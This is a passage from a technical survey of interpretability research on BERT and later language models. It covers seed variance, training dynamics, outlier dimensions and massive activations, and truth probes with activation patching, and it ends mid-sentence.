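Networks with similar accuracy can behave very differently. Sellam and colleagues used each rerun in a coreference system and measured how closely its choice of pronouns for occupations followed the share of men and women in those jobs. The system's accuracy stayed around 62.6%, but the correlation with job statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, though some of that variation came from training the coreference system. A researcher with only one of these networks could have reported almost no gender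 bias or a strong one.

They propose a statistical test, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for the choice of both seeds and test examples. It draws 25 networks at random from the 25, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and draws the test examples in the same way. It then recalculates the average score,

$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \hat{L}^*(S_j^*)$$

where $n_s$ is the number of networks and $\hat{L}^*(S_j^*)$ is the score of the $j$-th drawn network on the drawn examples. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the average could vary by chance.

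Sellam and colleagues used the test to compare two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they swapped the pronouns. Pretraining on this text from the start gave a correlation 0.064 lower than adding it at the end. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds but 0.132 when they also resampled the 60 occupations, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

A study of grammar in BERT needs only one trained network to show that training can produce an attention head that links objects to verbs, but it needs several to show that training usually does. Findings about the precise layer, or a difference of a point or two between layers, may well be specific to one run.

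### Which knowledge comes first

Researchers can also save copies of a network during training and test each one. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this with about 62 copies of RoBERTa-base from a run of one million updates. They tested grammar with linear probes and BLiMP's minimal pairs, factual and everyday knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "You can use ___ to bathe your dog", and simple reasoning with questions such as which of two objects is larger.

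The grammatical probes made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of the updates. Many of the BLiMP tests, including subject-verb agreement, improved at least as fast. Most tests of facts and everyday knowledge took more than half of the training to reach 97% of their best score. The network never learned most of the reasoning tasks. It compared the sizes of objects no better than chance, and its best score on choosing between words like "always" and "never" came before any training.

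Liu and colleagues found broadly the same order of learning with other kinds and amounts of text. The model may do well on grammar early partly because those tests are easier, but probes and minimal pairs agree, so the probes alone are unlikely to have produced the pattern. For most of the run, the saved copies were 20,000 updates apart, too far to show whether an ability appears suddenly.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base with three random seeds and tracked its syntactic attention during training. Syntactic attention is the tendency of some attention heads to link a word to its governor or dependents. For each grammatical relation, they selected the head that found the governor most often, as Clark and colleagues had done. They then combined these heads into one parsing score.

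They located sudden changes by looking for the point $t$ with the largest value of

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

where $f$ is a score and $\Delta$ a fixed number of training steps. If the score at four consecutive checkpoints is 20, 21, 40 and 45, the break is at the second one, where the next gain exceeds the last by $19 - 1 = 18$.

Syntactic attention appeared almost entirely during a steep drop in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply soon afterwards. The order was the same for all three seeds. The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores, so the abruptness was not an artifact of a scoring cutoff. They acknowledge that different training settings might still make the change more gradual.

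### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Attention might come before grammatical ability without contributing to it. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in T}\Big(\max_h a^h_{ij} + \max_h a^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, $T$ is the set of links that an automatic parser found in the text, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. The maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. For example, if the highest attention in any head is 0.6 from "chef" to "was" and 0.3 from "was" to "chef", the link between them adds 0.0009 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 0.001.

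The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. A lower loss is better, and the other scores are percentages.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability. It also made BERT worse at predicting words, which could have lowered the BLiMP score by itself. But rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss much more and left the BLiMP score at 74, so a model can be worse at predicting words without being worse at grammar.

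This is causal evidence because Chen and colleagues changed the attention, kept the rest of the training the same, and observed the effect on grammatical ability. They also shifted when syntactic attention appeared, and grammatical ability still rose after it. Unlike a network whose hidden states are edited after training, these networks had 100,000 training steps to find another way to handle grammar, and they only partly succeeded.

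Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong in general. Guessing scores 50 on BLiMP, and networks with syntactic attention suppressed still scored 17 points above that, compared with 24 for normal networks. Chen and colleagues also say that the network eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

The penalty may also affect more than syntactic attention. Because so many dependencies link adjacent words, it discourages attention to neighbours in general, and attention in the suppressed networks depended less on position. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely related to syntactic attention. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to separate the effect of syntax from that of distance.

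Among the 25 MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attention parsing score and accuracy on BLiMP. (They report an $R^2$ of −317, which is impossible for an ordinary fitted line, so it is unclear how they calculated it.) This needn't conflict with the experiment, because if all 25 networks have developed syntactic attention, small differences between them are weak evidence about a network without it. The same reasoning weakens the argument that Agarwal and colleagues based on a similar lack of correlation.

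Brief suppression helped slightly. Networks released after 3,000 steps developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly, though their advantage in predicting words faded with longer training. At about 6,000 steps, networks that were still suppressed began to improve in a different way, apparently by using more distant words with less regard for syntax. Networks released during this change did worst, and those released after it no longer developed the usual burst of syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete early in training.

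### The order of learning in speech models

Unlike a network trained on text, which receives words as input, a network trained on recordings has to identify them in continuous sound. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* follows six models as they train on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. It measures nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, and compares the results with those of a model trained on non-speech sounds.

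In four of the six models, acoustic information reached its maximum first, followed by speech sounds, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and syntax. In one of these models, most linguistic scores passed those of the non-speech model after about 10,000 steps, but parts of speech took about 25,000 and syntactic trees about 50,000. Models that differed only in their random seed learned in much the same order.

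The other two models learned the different kinds of structure more nearly in parallel. They were trained to predict labels derived from the hidden states of an already trained speech model, whereas two of the first four predicted labels derived from simple acoustic features. The order of learning therefore depends partly on the training task.

RoBERTa learns syntax early in training and most of these speech models learn it late, but the two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues compared grammar with facts and reasoning, which the speech study didn't test, and the speech models first had to learn things that RoBERTa's tokeniser already provides. Syntax may also come late in speech because it requires combining information over longer stretches of sound. To find out whether syntax depends on words, the researchers suggest an experiment like that of Chen and colleagues, which would suppress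 information about word forms during training and test whether syntax still emerges.

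## Outlier dimensions in BERT's hidden states

A few of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base's hidden states take values far from the rest, in the same positions across layers and for almost any text. Researchers call them outlier dimensions or rogue dimensions. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, collected 3.68 million hidden states from film reviews and online questions. Coordinate 557 (counting from zero) had the lowest value in 96.6% of them. Many methods for studying BERT treat all coordinates alike, so the outliers can dominate any measurement that adds them up, such as the similarity between two word vectors. Disabling the outlier dimensions makes BERT's predictions much worse.

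### How the definitions differ

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) defines outliers by the network's parameters, specifically the learned scale and shift that layer normalisation applies to each coordinate at the end of each BERT layer. A coordinate counts as an outlier if both its scale and its shift are at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, coordinates 308 and 381. An outlying scale can be unusually small as well as large. In layer 10, the scale of coordinate 381 is 0.254, while the average is 0.801. Kovaleva and colleagues had to relax the rule to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

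Some coordinates with extreme parameters turn out not to matter, so Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, also require that disabling an outlier reduce accuracy on the inference task MNLI at least five times as much as usual. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, instead define outliers as single values in the output of a layer's feed-forward network that are more than six standard deviations from the mean. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call coordinates that dominate measures of similarity "rogue dimensions".

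These definitions can pick out different coordinates. Bondarenko and colleagues started from the same published copy of BERT-base as Kovaleva and colleagues, but found the most outliers at coordinate 180. They had fine-tuned the network and measured values before the final layer normalisation, which may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues' coordinate 557 may come from another copy, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that outlier positions differ between copies from different sources.

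The definitions also involve different tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues report abnormal values at their outlier coordinates in up to 95% of tokens, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues found more than 97% of their outliers at SEP, full stops and commas. The researchers may therefore be using one name for two related phenomena, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

The positions also depend on the training run, though training generally seems to produce a few outliers. When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base themselves, the main outlier was at coordinate 81, whereas in Facebook's version it is at 588. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers at 218 and 674 in one of the MultiBERTs.

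### Disabling 48 parameters

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate by setting its scale and shift to zero in the last normalisation of every layer, so that each layer always outputs zero at that coordinate. In BERT-base this changes 24 parameters per coordinate, so disabling both outliers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. They then measured the loss on masked words, and repeated the test 1,000 times with the same number of randomly chosen ordinary coordinates.

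| Network | Parameters set to zero | Loss, intact network | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

A loss of 2.30 means that BERT-base gives the right word a probability of about 10% on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. RoBERTa without its outliers replaced some visible words with nonsense.

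The damage comes from removing the same coordinate in many layers, and size alone doesn't explain it. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest scales anywhere in BERT-base, along with their shifts, the loss rose only to 2.74. When they disabled the 24 largest shifts instead, it rose to 3.42. Disabling the outliers in only the first or last layer also had little effect.

The fine-tuned versions of BERT-base also did much worse without the two outliers. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.1 to 56.2, the score for judging sentence acceptability fell from 56.8 to 24.5, and the score for rating sentence similarity fell from 88.8 to 44.7. Disabling random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points. Each outlier mattered more for a different task. Disabling only coordinate 308 lowered the similarity score by 23.4 points and the acceptability score by 2.2, while disabling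 only coordinate 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and got a similar drop on MNLI, from 84.5 to 58.4.

This fragility is surprising because fine-tuned BERT can usually lose an attention head without much harm. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outlier coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the fragility doesn't show that the coordinates store knowledge BERT can't keep elsewhere. Either the rest of the network adapted to their absence, or the labelled examples supplied what was missing.

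Puccetti and colleagues found that without the outliers, BERT predicts common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough. They also found that layer 10 loses its vertical attention patterns, such as those centred on SEP, and suggest that this loss of focus may cause the drop in accuracy. If so, much of the damage comes from attention going to unsuitable words.

### How one coordinate can dominate cosine similarity

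The usual measure of how alike two word vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is also a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel use the terms of this sum to measure each coordinate's influence. They average each term over many random pairs of tokens and divide it by the average cosine:

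$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\text{average of } u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)}{\text{average of } \cos(u,v)}$$

An invented case shows how large a share can get. Suppose 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with a variance of 0.25, and the last one is always 20. For two unrelated words, the products of the 767 ordinary coordinates average zero, so the expected numerator of the cosine is $20 \times 20 = 400$. The squared length of each vector is about $767 \times 0.25 + 400 = 591.75$. The expected cosine is therefore about

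$$\frac{400}{591.75} \approx 0.68$$

The words have nothing in common, but they look similar because the last coordinate is the same for every word. Without that coordinate, their similarity would be 0, so the coordinate accounts for 100% of it.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured the real shares with 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows some of the results.

| Network and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of the largest coordinate (%) | Share of the three largest (%) |
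|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, input embedding | 0.07 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 2 | 0.22 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| BERT-base, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| BERT-base, layer 12 | 0.37 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

In two sets of static word embeddings, no coordinate accounted for more than about 10% of the similarity between random words. In XLNet, another language model from 2019, a single coordinate accounted for nearly all of it.

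A constant coordinate would raise all the cosines, but which pairs are more similar than others would still depend on the other coordinates. The problem is worse if the large coordinate also varies. In the invented case, suppose it is 20 for some tokens and 5 for the others. The expected cosine is 0.68 for two tokens with 20, 0.12 for two with 5, and 0.28 for a mixed pair. Similarity then depends mostly on which group each token is in.

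BERT's upper layers resemble this second case. When Timkey and van Schijndel recalculated every cosine without the most influential coordinate, the new values explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones at layer 11 of BERT-base. The coordinates with the most variation often respond to trivial things, such as whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the input.

### Recovering the similarity between words

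The remedy is to standardise the hidden states. One subtracts each coordinate's average over a large text and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Unlike layer normalisation, standardisation rescales each coordinate using its own mean and standard deviation across tokens. A coordinate that varies between 18 and 22 then has no more influence than one that varies between −1 and 1.

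To test whether standardising helps, Timkey and van Schijndel used four datasets in which people rated the similarity or relatedness of word pairs. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines with the human ratings. Standardising improved the agreement in every layer of the four models except BERT's early layers. Converting each vector's coordinates to ranks also improved it, in every layer. After standardising, cosines from the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

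A 2019 study by Ethayarajh found that random words in the upper layers of such models look almost as similar to each other as the same word does to itself in different sentences, which suggests that context replaces a word's identity there. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five most influential coordinates, the same word was clearly more similar to itself than to random words in every layer, and the average cosine between random words never rose above 0.25. Researchers who relied on raw cosines had therefore overstated how much context changes a word's vector.

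Outliers don't explain all the weaknesses of BERT's raw vectors. Luo and colleagues represented sentences by averaging their hidden states and compared the cosines between these averages with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. Setting the outliers to zero improved the best result for BERT-base on all seven, in one case from 58.6 to 63.1, but averaged static GloVe embeddings still did better on four.

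Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions. They hardly mattered in GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The damage reported in *BERT Busters* does not necessarily contradict these results, because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each outlier in all layers together. They too found little effect from the last layer alone.

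### Position as the cause

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to the position vectors that BERT adds to its input. In BERT-base, only the vector for the first position has an extreme value at coordinate 557. They argue that layer normalisation spreads this extreme value to every token and that skip connections then carry it to higher layers. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onward.

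They also trained a linear probe to predict a token's position. They measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of the coordinate times its weight in the probe. The outliers contributed most. This is weak evidence, because a coordinate with a very large value gets a high contribution even if its weight is modest and its value barely changes with position.

A more direct test compared two versions of RoBERTa-base trained on Wikipedia, one with position vectors and one without. The version without them had no outliers, but its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. A network that can't tell word order learns so much less that it might lack outliers for many other reasons.

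Results from *BERT Busters* also count against a simple version of this explanation. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the relevant coordinates of the input embeddings, including the position vectors, to zero, the distortion in the higher layers remained. Position vectors could still help outliers form during training, but the trained network doesn't seem to need them to produce outliers.

### Token frequency as the cause

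Puccetti and colleagues found that the values of BERT's two outlier coordinates correlate with how common a token was in the training text, far more strongly than those of random coordinates. For coordinate 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was high in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate did more damage to word prediction in the late ones. Puccetti and colleagues think both frequency and position may play a role.

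To test whether token frequency causes outliers, researchers trained three versions of BERT-medium, a smaller model, from the same starting parameters. The first version's training text had a SEP token after every sentence. The second's had one SEP per 256 tokens, which made SEP about ten times rarer. The third's had a SEP after every sentence, but with many occurrences of common words replaced by random rare ones.

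| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| SEP after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| SEP once per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| SEP after every sentence, fewer common words | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third version supports the explanation, since disabling its worst outlier lowered performance by only 2.4 points. But as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge, replacing words also damaged the text, so this network may depend less on its outliers because it learned less. The second version fits poorly with their claim that SEP's high frequency contributes to the effect, because SEP was much rarer but disabling the worst outlier did more than twice as much damage. They suggest that this network relied more on a single outlier because it had only one.

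They also found outliers in the Vision Transformer, which processes images as a grid of patches. Disabling two coordinates reduced its accuracy at sorting pictures into 100 classes from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. An image model has no vocabulary, so uneven word frequencies can't be the whole cause of outliers.

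### Attention heads that need to do nothing

The third explanation came from engineers who wanted to run BERT with less memory and computation. A common method is quantisation, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 32 and so allows only 256 different values. Suppose a layer's numbers all lie between −1 and 1, except for one that is 60. The 256 values must then cover −1 to 60 in steps of about 0.24, which leaves only about nine for the numbers between −1 and 1. A narrower range would represent those numbers more precisely but cut off the outlier.

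Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found that outliers in BERT-base's hidden states make the model hard to quantise. Its average GLUE score fell from 83.1 to 71.0 when they quantised everything, but did not fall when they quantised only the parameters. Quantising all the hidden states reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.9 to 42.7, but accuracy was 82.6 when they left the sum of the feed-forward network's input and output unquantised. That sum contained outliers, often at the SEP token, and attention heads in the next layer used a few coordinates to make most tokens attend to SEP.

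Two years later, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Like Clark and colleagues, they think attending to SEP lets a head do nothing. To do exactly nothing, the head would have to give every other token zero weight, but the formula for attention weights can't produce an exact zero. With 128 tokens, SEP's score must exceed the others by 9.4 to get 99% of the weight, and by 11.8 to get 99.9%. Getting 100% would require an infinite difference, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

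Layer normalisation weakens this push. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 10 and the other 767 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Normalisation turns the 10 into 9.4. Raising the original value to 100 produces only 26.7, because the outlier also increases the standard deviation that it is divided by. The feed-forward network must therefore output very large values to get moderately larger scores in the next layer.

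One doubtful detail of their analysis is the link between coordinate 180 and the third attention head. Their reason is that each head works on its own block of 64 coordinates, but BERT's heads compute their queries, keys and values from all 768 coordinates of the hidden state.

The better evidence comes from retraining. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base with two changes to attention, each of which gives heads an easier way to do nothing. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

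$$a' = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,a + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here $a$ is the ordinary attention weight, and $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are constants. With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, a weight of 0.02 becomes $1.03 \times 0.02 - 0.03 = -0.009$, which the formula clips to zero. Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 for each token, so a value near 0 nearly removes the head's output for that token.

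| Attention in BERT-base | Perplexity | Average largest value | Perplexity after 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |

Both changes nearly eliminated the extreme values, and the networks predicted hidden words at least as well as before. These experiments therefore avoid the main weakness of the retraining tests for position and frequency, which both produced worse networks. The modified networks still had position vectors, and common words were still just as frequent in their training text, so neither position vectors nor common words are enough to produce large outliers.

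The explanation is still incomplete. In OPT, a model that reads left to right, clipped softmax reduced the largest values but made the distribution more extreme overall, and quantisation worked worse. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this, though gated attention did work in OPT. They also measured extreme values at the output of attention layers, not the layer-normalisation parameters studied in *BERT Busters*, so their results don't show that coordinates like 308 and 381 would lose their importance too.

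The three explanations are partly compatible. When an attention head has no useful update to make, it can attend to tokens that leave the hidden state nearly unchanged. SEP, full stops and the first token are good candidates because they are common or always in the same place. Frequency and position may therefore determine which tokens have outliers, while the outliers are large because heads must sometimes make almost no update.

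### Consequences for probes and trees

A linear probe can mostly ignore outliers. If a coordinate is 20 times larger than the others, the probe can give it a weight 20 times smaller, and the probe's constant term can offset a constant value. Luo and colleagues confirmed this with linear classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive. Setting BERT's outlier to zero changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most half a point. Scale can still have some effect if training penalises large weights, because a large coordinate needs only a small weight, which is penalised less.

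Hewitt and Manning's tree distances are also fairly safe from outlier dimensions. Their probe works on the difference between two hidden states, which cancels anything they share, and its matrix can shrink a coordinate that varies too much. Even raw distances between hidden states are less vulnerable than cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the highest variance at layer 7 of BERT-base, where the structural probe did best, the remaining distances still explained 98% of the variation in the original ones. At layer 11, they explained only 43%.

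Outlier dimensions are more likely to distort methods that train no parameters. For example, clustering raw hidden states may produce one cluster of punctuation and another of everything else, regardless of which grammatical categories BERT encodes. An encoding probe that sums its errors over all coordinates would also give most weight to those with high variance. Standardising each coordinate first reduces both problems.

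Outliers could also complicate erasure experiments. Common tokens have unusual values at the outlier coordinates, and many common tokens are function words, such as "the" and "and". Erasing part of speech from a middle layer might therefore also change an outlier coordinate, and BERT could fail because its attention heads became less focused. A control that removes random directions would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal the correlated features that Kumar and colleagues describe. A better control would repeat the erasure but leave the outlier coordinates unchanged.

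Outlier dimensions can also distort comparisons between layers. The last layers appear to lose information about word meaning when researchers measure it with raw cosines, but standardising the dimensions largely removes this effect. Outliers can't easily explain why linear probes for grammar also do worse near the top, because those probes can learn to rescale each dimension.

### From BERT to massive activations

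BERT's strongest outliers are mostly in the output of the feed-forward networks. Bondarenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dettmers and colleagues, which found that in large enough language models outliers appear after every linear layer, including those that compute queries, keys and values. One way to compress these larger models is to keep the outlier coordinates at higher precision and store the rest in 8 bits, but this takes special hardware support or extra computation.

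Since 2024, researchers have mostly discussed the phenomenon under the name "massive activations". *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises the 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which described them as a few nearly constant, extreme values at fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token or at separators. They therefore resemble the outliers at SEP more than a coordinate that is extreme for almost every token. They act as a constant bias on attention. When Sun and colleagues gave the network separate parameters for such a bias, massive activations didn't form, which fits the explanation that attention heads need a way to do nothing.

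Massive activations also appear suddenly from one layer to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer. After that layer, the affected vectors keep pointing in nearly the same direction, which gives later attention layers less varied input.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the link between large values and concentrated attention largely to pre-norm, a design that applies layer normalisation before each step instead of after it. Changing this design made the two occur separately. This can't explain the link in BERT, which normalises after each step and still has outliers at the tokens its heads attend to most.

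Pre-norm also makes the size of the values puzzling. A head in such a network receives only the normalised vector, so making the whole vector ten times longer does not change the head's output. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes an explanation based on training. A token that attracts attention from all the others also receives large gradients, the signals used to adjust the network's parameters. Normalisation divides these gradients by the vector's length, so a very long vector greatly reduces them. A modification called V-scale, which weakens the gradients in another way, greatly reduced the massive activations, but attention remained concentrated. Heads can therefore focus on one token without enormous values, at least in pre-norm networks.

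None of these explanations accounts for why outliers occupy single coordinates. A network could just as well spread the same large vector over all 768 coordinates. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, research from 2023 ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the reason and identified Adam, a widely used training algorithm, as the cause. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each parameter, so it treats individual coordinates differently from other directions.

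Engineers have kept redesigning attention so that outliers don't form. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* lists several such designs, including a 2025 gated version by Qiu and colleagues. Other engineers remove the skip connections, which carry large values from one layer to the next. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) describes an early attempt that needed about five times as many training steps as a normal network. A 2026 method by Ji and colleagues trains as efficiently as a network with skip connections, but it has trouble beyond 12 layers, the depth of BERT-base.

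## How later interpretability research took up these methods

Researchers now use probes, interventions and random baselines on generative models far larger than BERT, usually to study something other than grammar. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

### From grammar to truth

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for any property that people can label. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for truth in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They took the hidden state near the end of each statement, usually at the full stop, and trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones.

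In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons scored above 95% on statements about what Spanish words mean. This is better evidence than a high score on more number comparisons would be, because a probe can't learn Spanish vocabulary from numbers.

The probes might have detected probability rather than truth, since true statements are often more likely to appear in text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text that states no facts and ends in either a very likely or a very unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. For example, "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Probability therefore doesn't explain the main result, though Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

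Probes that separate true statements from false ones can fail on negation in a model's lower layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated facts, the same probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above every true one, while probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. The lower-layer probes probably detected whether two things go together, such as a city and its country. BERT made a similar mistake when it predicted "bird" after "A robin is not a".

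In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give one possible reason why a model that only predicts text would encode truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false, recognising a false statement helps to predict what follows. They trained a one-layer Transformer on such text. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

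### Old controls in new studies

Researchers have adapted several controls from the BERT studies to these probes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) looked for the parts of small language models that make truth harder to read, and used the random-direction control from amnesic probing. Removing the component parallel to the truth direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. As in the BERT studies, the targeted direction may still carry something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

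Control tasks have changed more. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe that memorised the labels could score well on new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the method more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs, and several recent studies shuffle the labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe sorted the evidence given to a model into three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, its accuracy averaged 0.332, which is chance.

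That result is less reassuring than it looks, because even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise would score at chance on shuffled labels, which follow no rule that carries over to new examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) more accurately describes shuffling as a test of whether a probe could do well just from the label proportions or the way researchers fitted it.

Memorisation is less of a concern for probes that learn very little. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions computed from one set of examples and applied to another without further training, and concludes that control tasks must be adapted for them. It uses two controls: random directions, and directions computed from random labels. The two controls' results differed more in spread than in average, so the paper compares the real direction's result with the spread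 of each.

Like earlier probes, truth probes can miss information that is there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that failed although the correct answer was linearly recoverable from the hidden states. A probe trained on more varied contexts recovered the answer perfectly in the main test, but that probe also had more training data, so the variety may not fully explain the improvement.

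### Replacing hidden states between runs

Erasure needs a classifier and can leave a hidden state that no real text would produce. Activation patching, sometimes called activation replacement, needs no classifier. It copies in a hidden state from another run of the same model. Two groups, one led by Vig and the other by Geiger, first used it on neural networks in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Amnesic probing was introduced the same year, so the two methods developed in parallel.

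Marks and Tegmark used replacement to find out which hidden states to probe:

1. Give the model two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and store all the hidden states.
2. Run the same prompt with "Chicago" instead of "Toronto", which makes the last statement false.
3. During this second run, replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the stored one, and let the later layers continue as usual.
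4. Record the difference between the log-probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE".
5. Repeat this for every token and layer.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of hidden states made a large difference. One was at the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. The third was at the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark suspected that it encoded whether the statement was true.

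This method shows researchers where the relevant information is, and the vector they insert comes from real text. But it replaces everything that differs between the two runs. The hidden state at the full stop might also record that the city is Toronto, so replacement alone can't show that the model uses truth. The combination is also artificial, because the model wouldn't normally have a Toronto hidden state in a sentence about Chicago.

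Marks and Tegmark therefore made a narrower change, by adding a truth direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They compared directions from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average hidden states of true and false statements. Suppose truth lies along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature, equally common in true and false statements, lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The unrelated feature cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so $\theta$ points along $(1, 0)$. If that feature varies a lot, a classifier does better with $(0.8, -0.6)$ than with $\theta$, because $(0.8, -0.6)$ is orthogonal to the feature: $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. This direction sorts statements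 well but works poorly for changing their truth value. Kumar and colleagues had found a related fault in the classifiers used for erasing properties.

To measure the effect on false statements, Marks and Tegmark used

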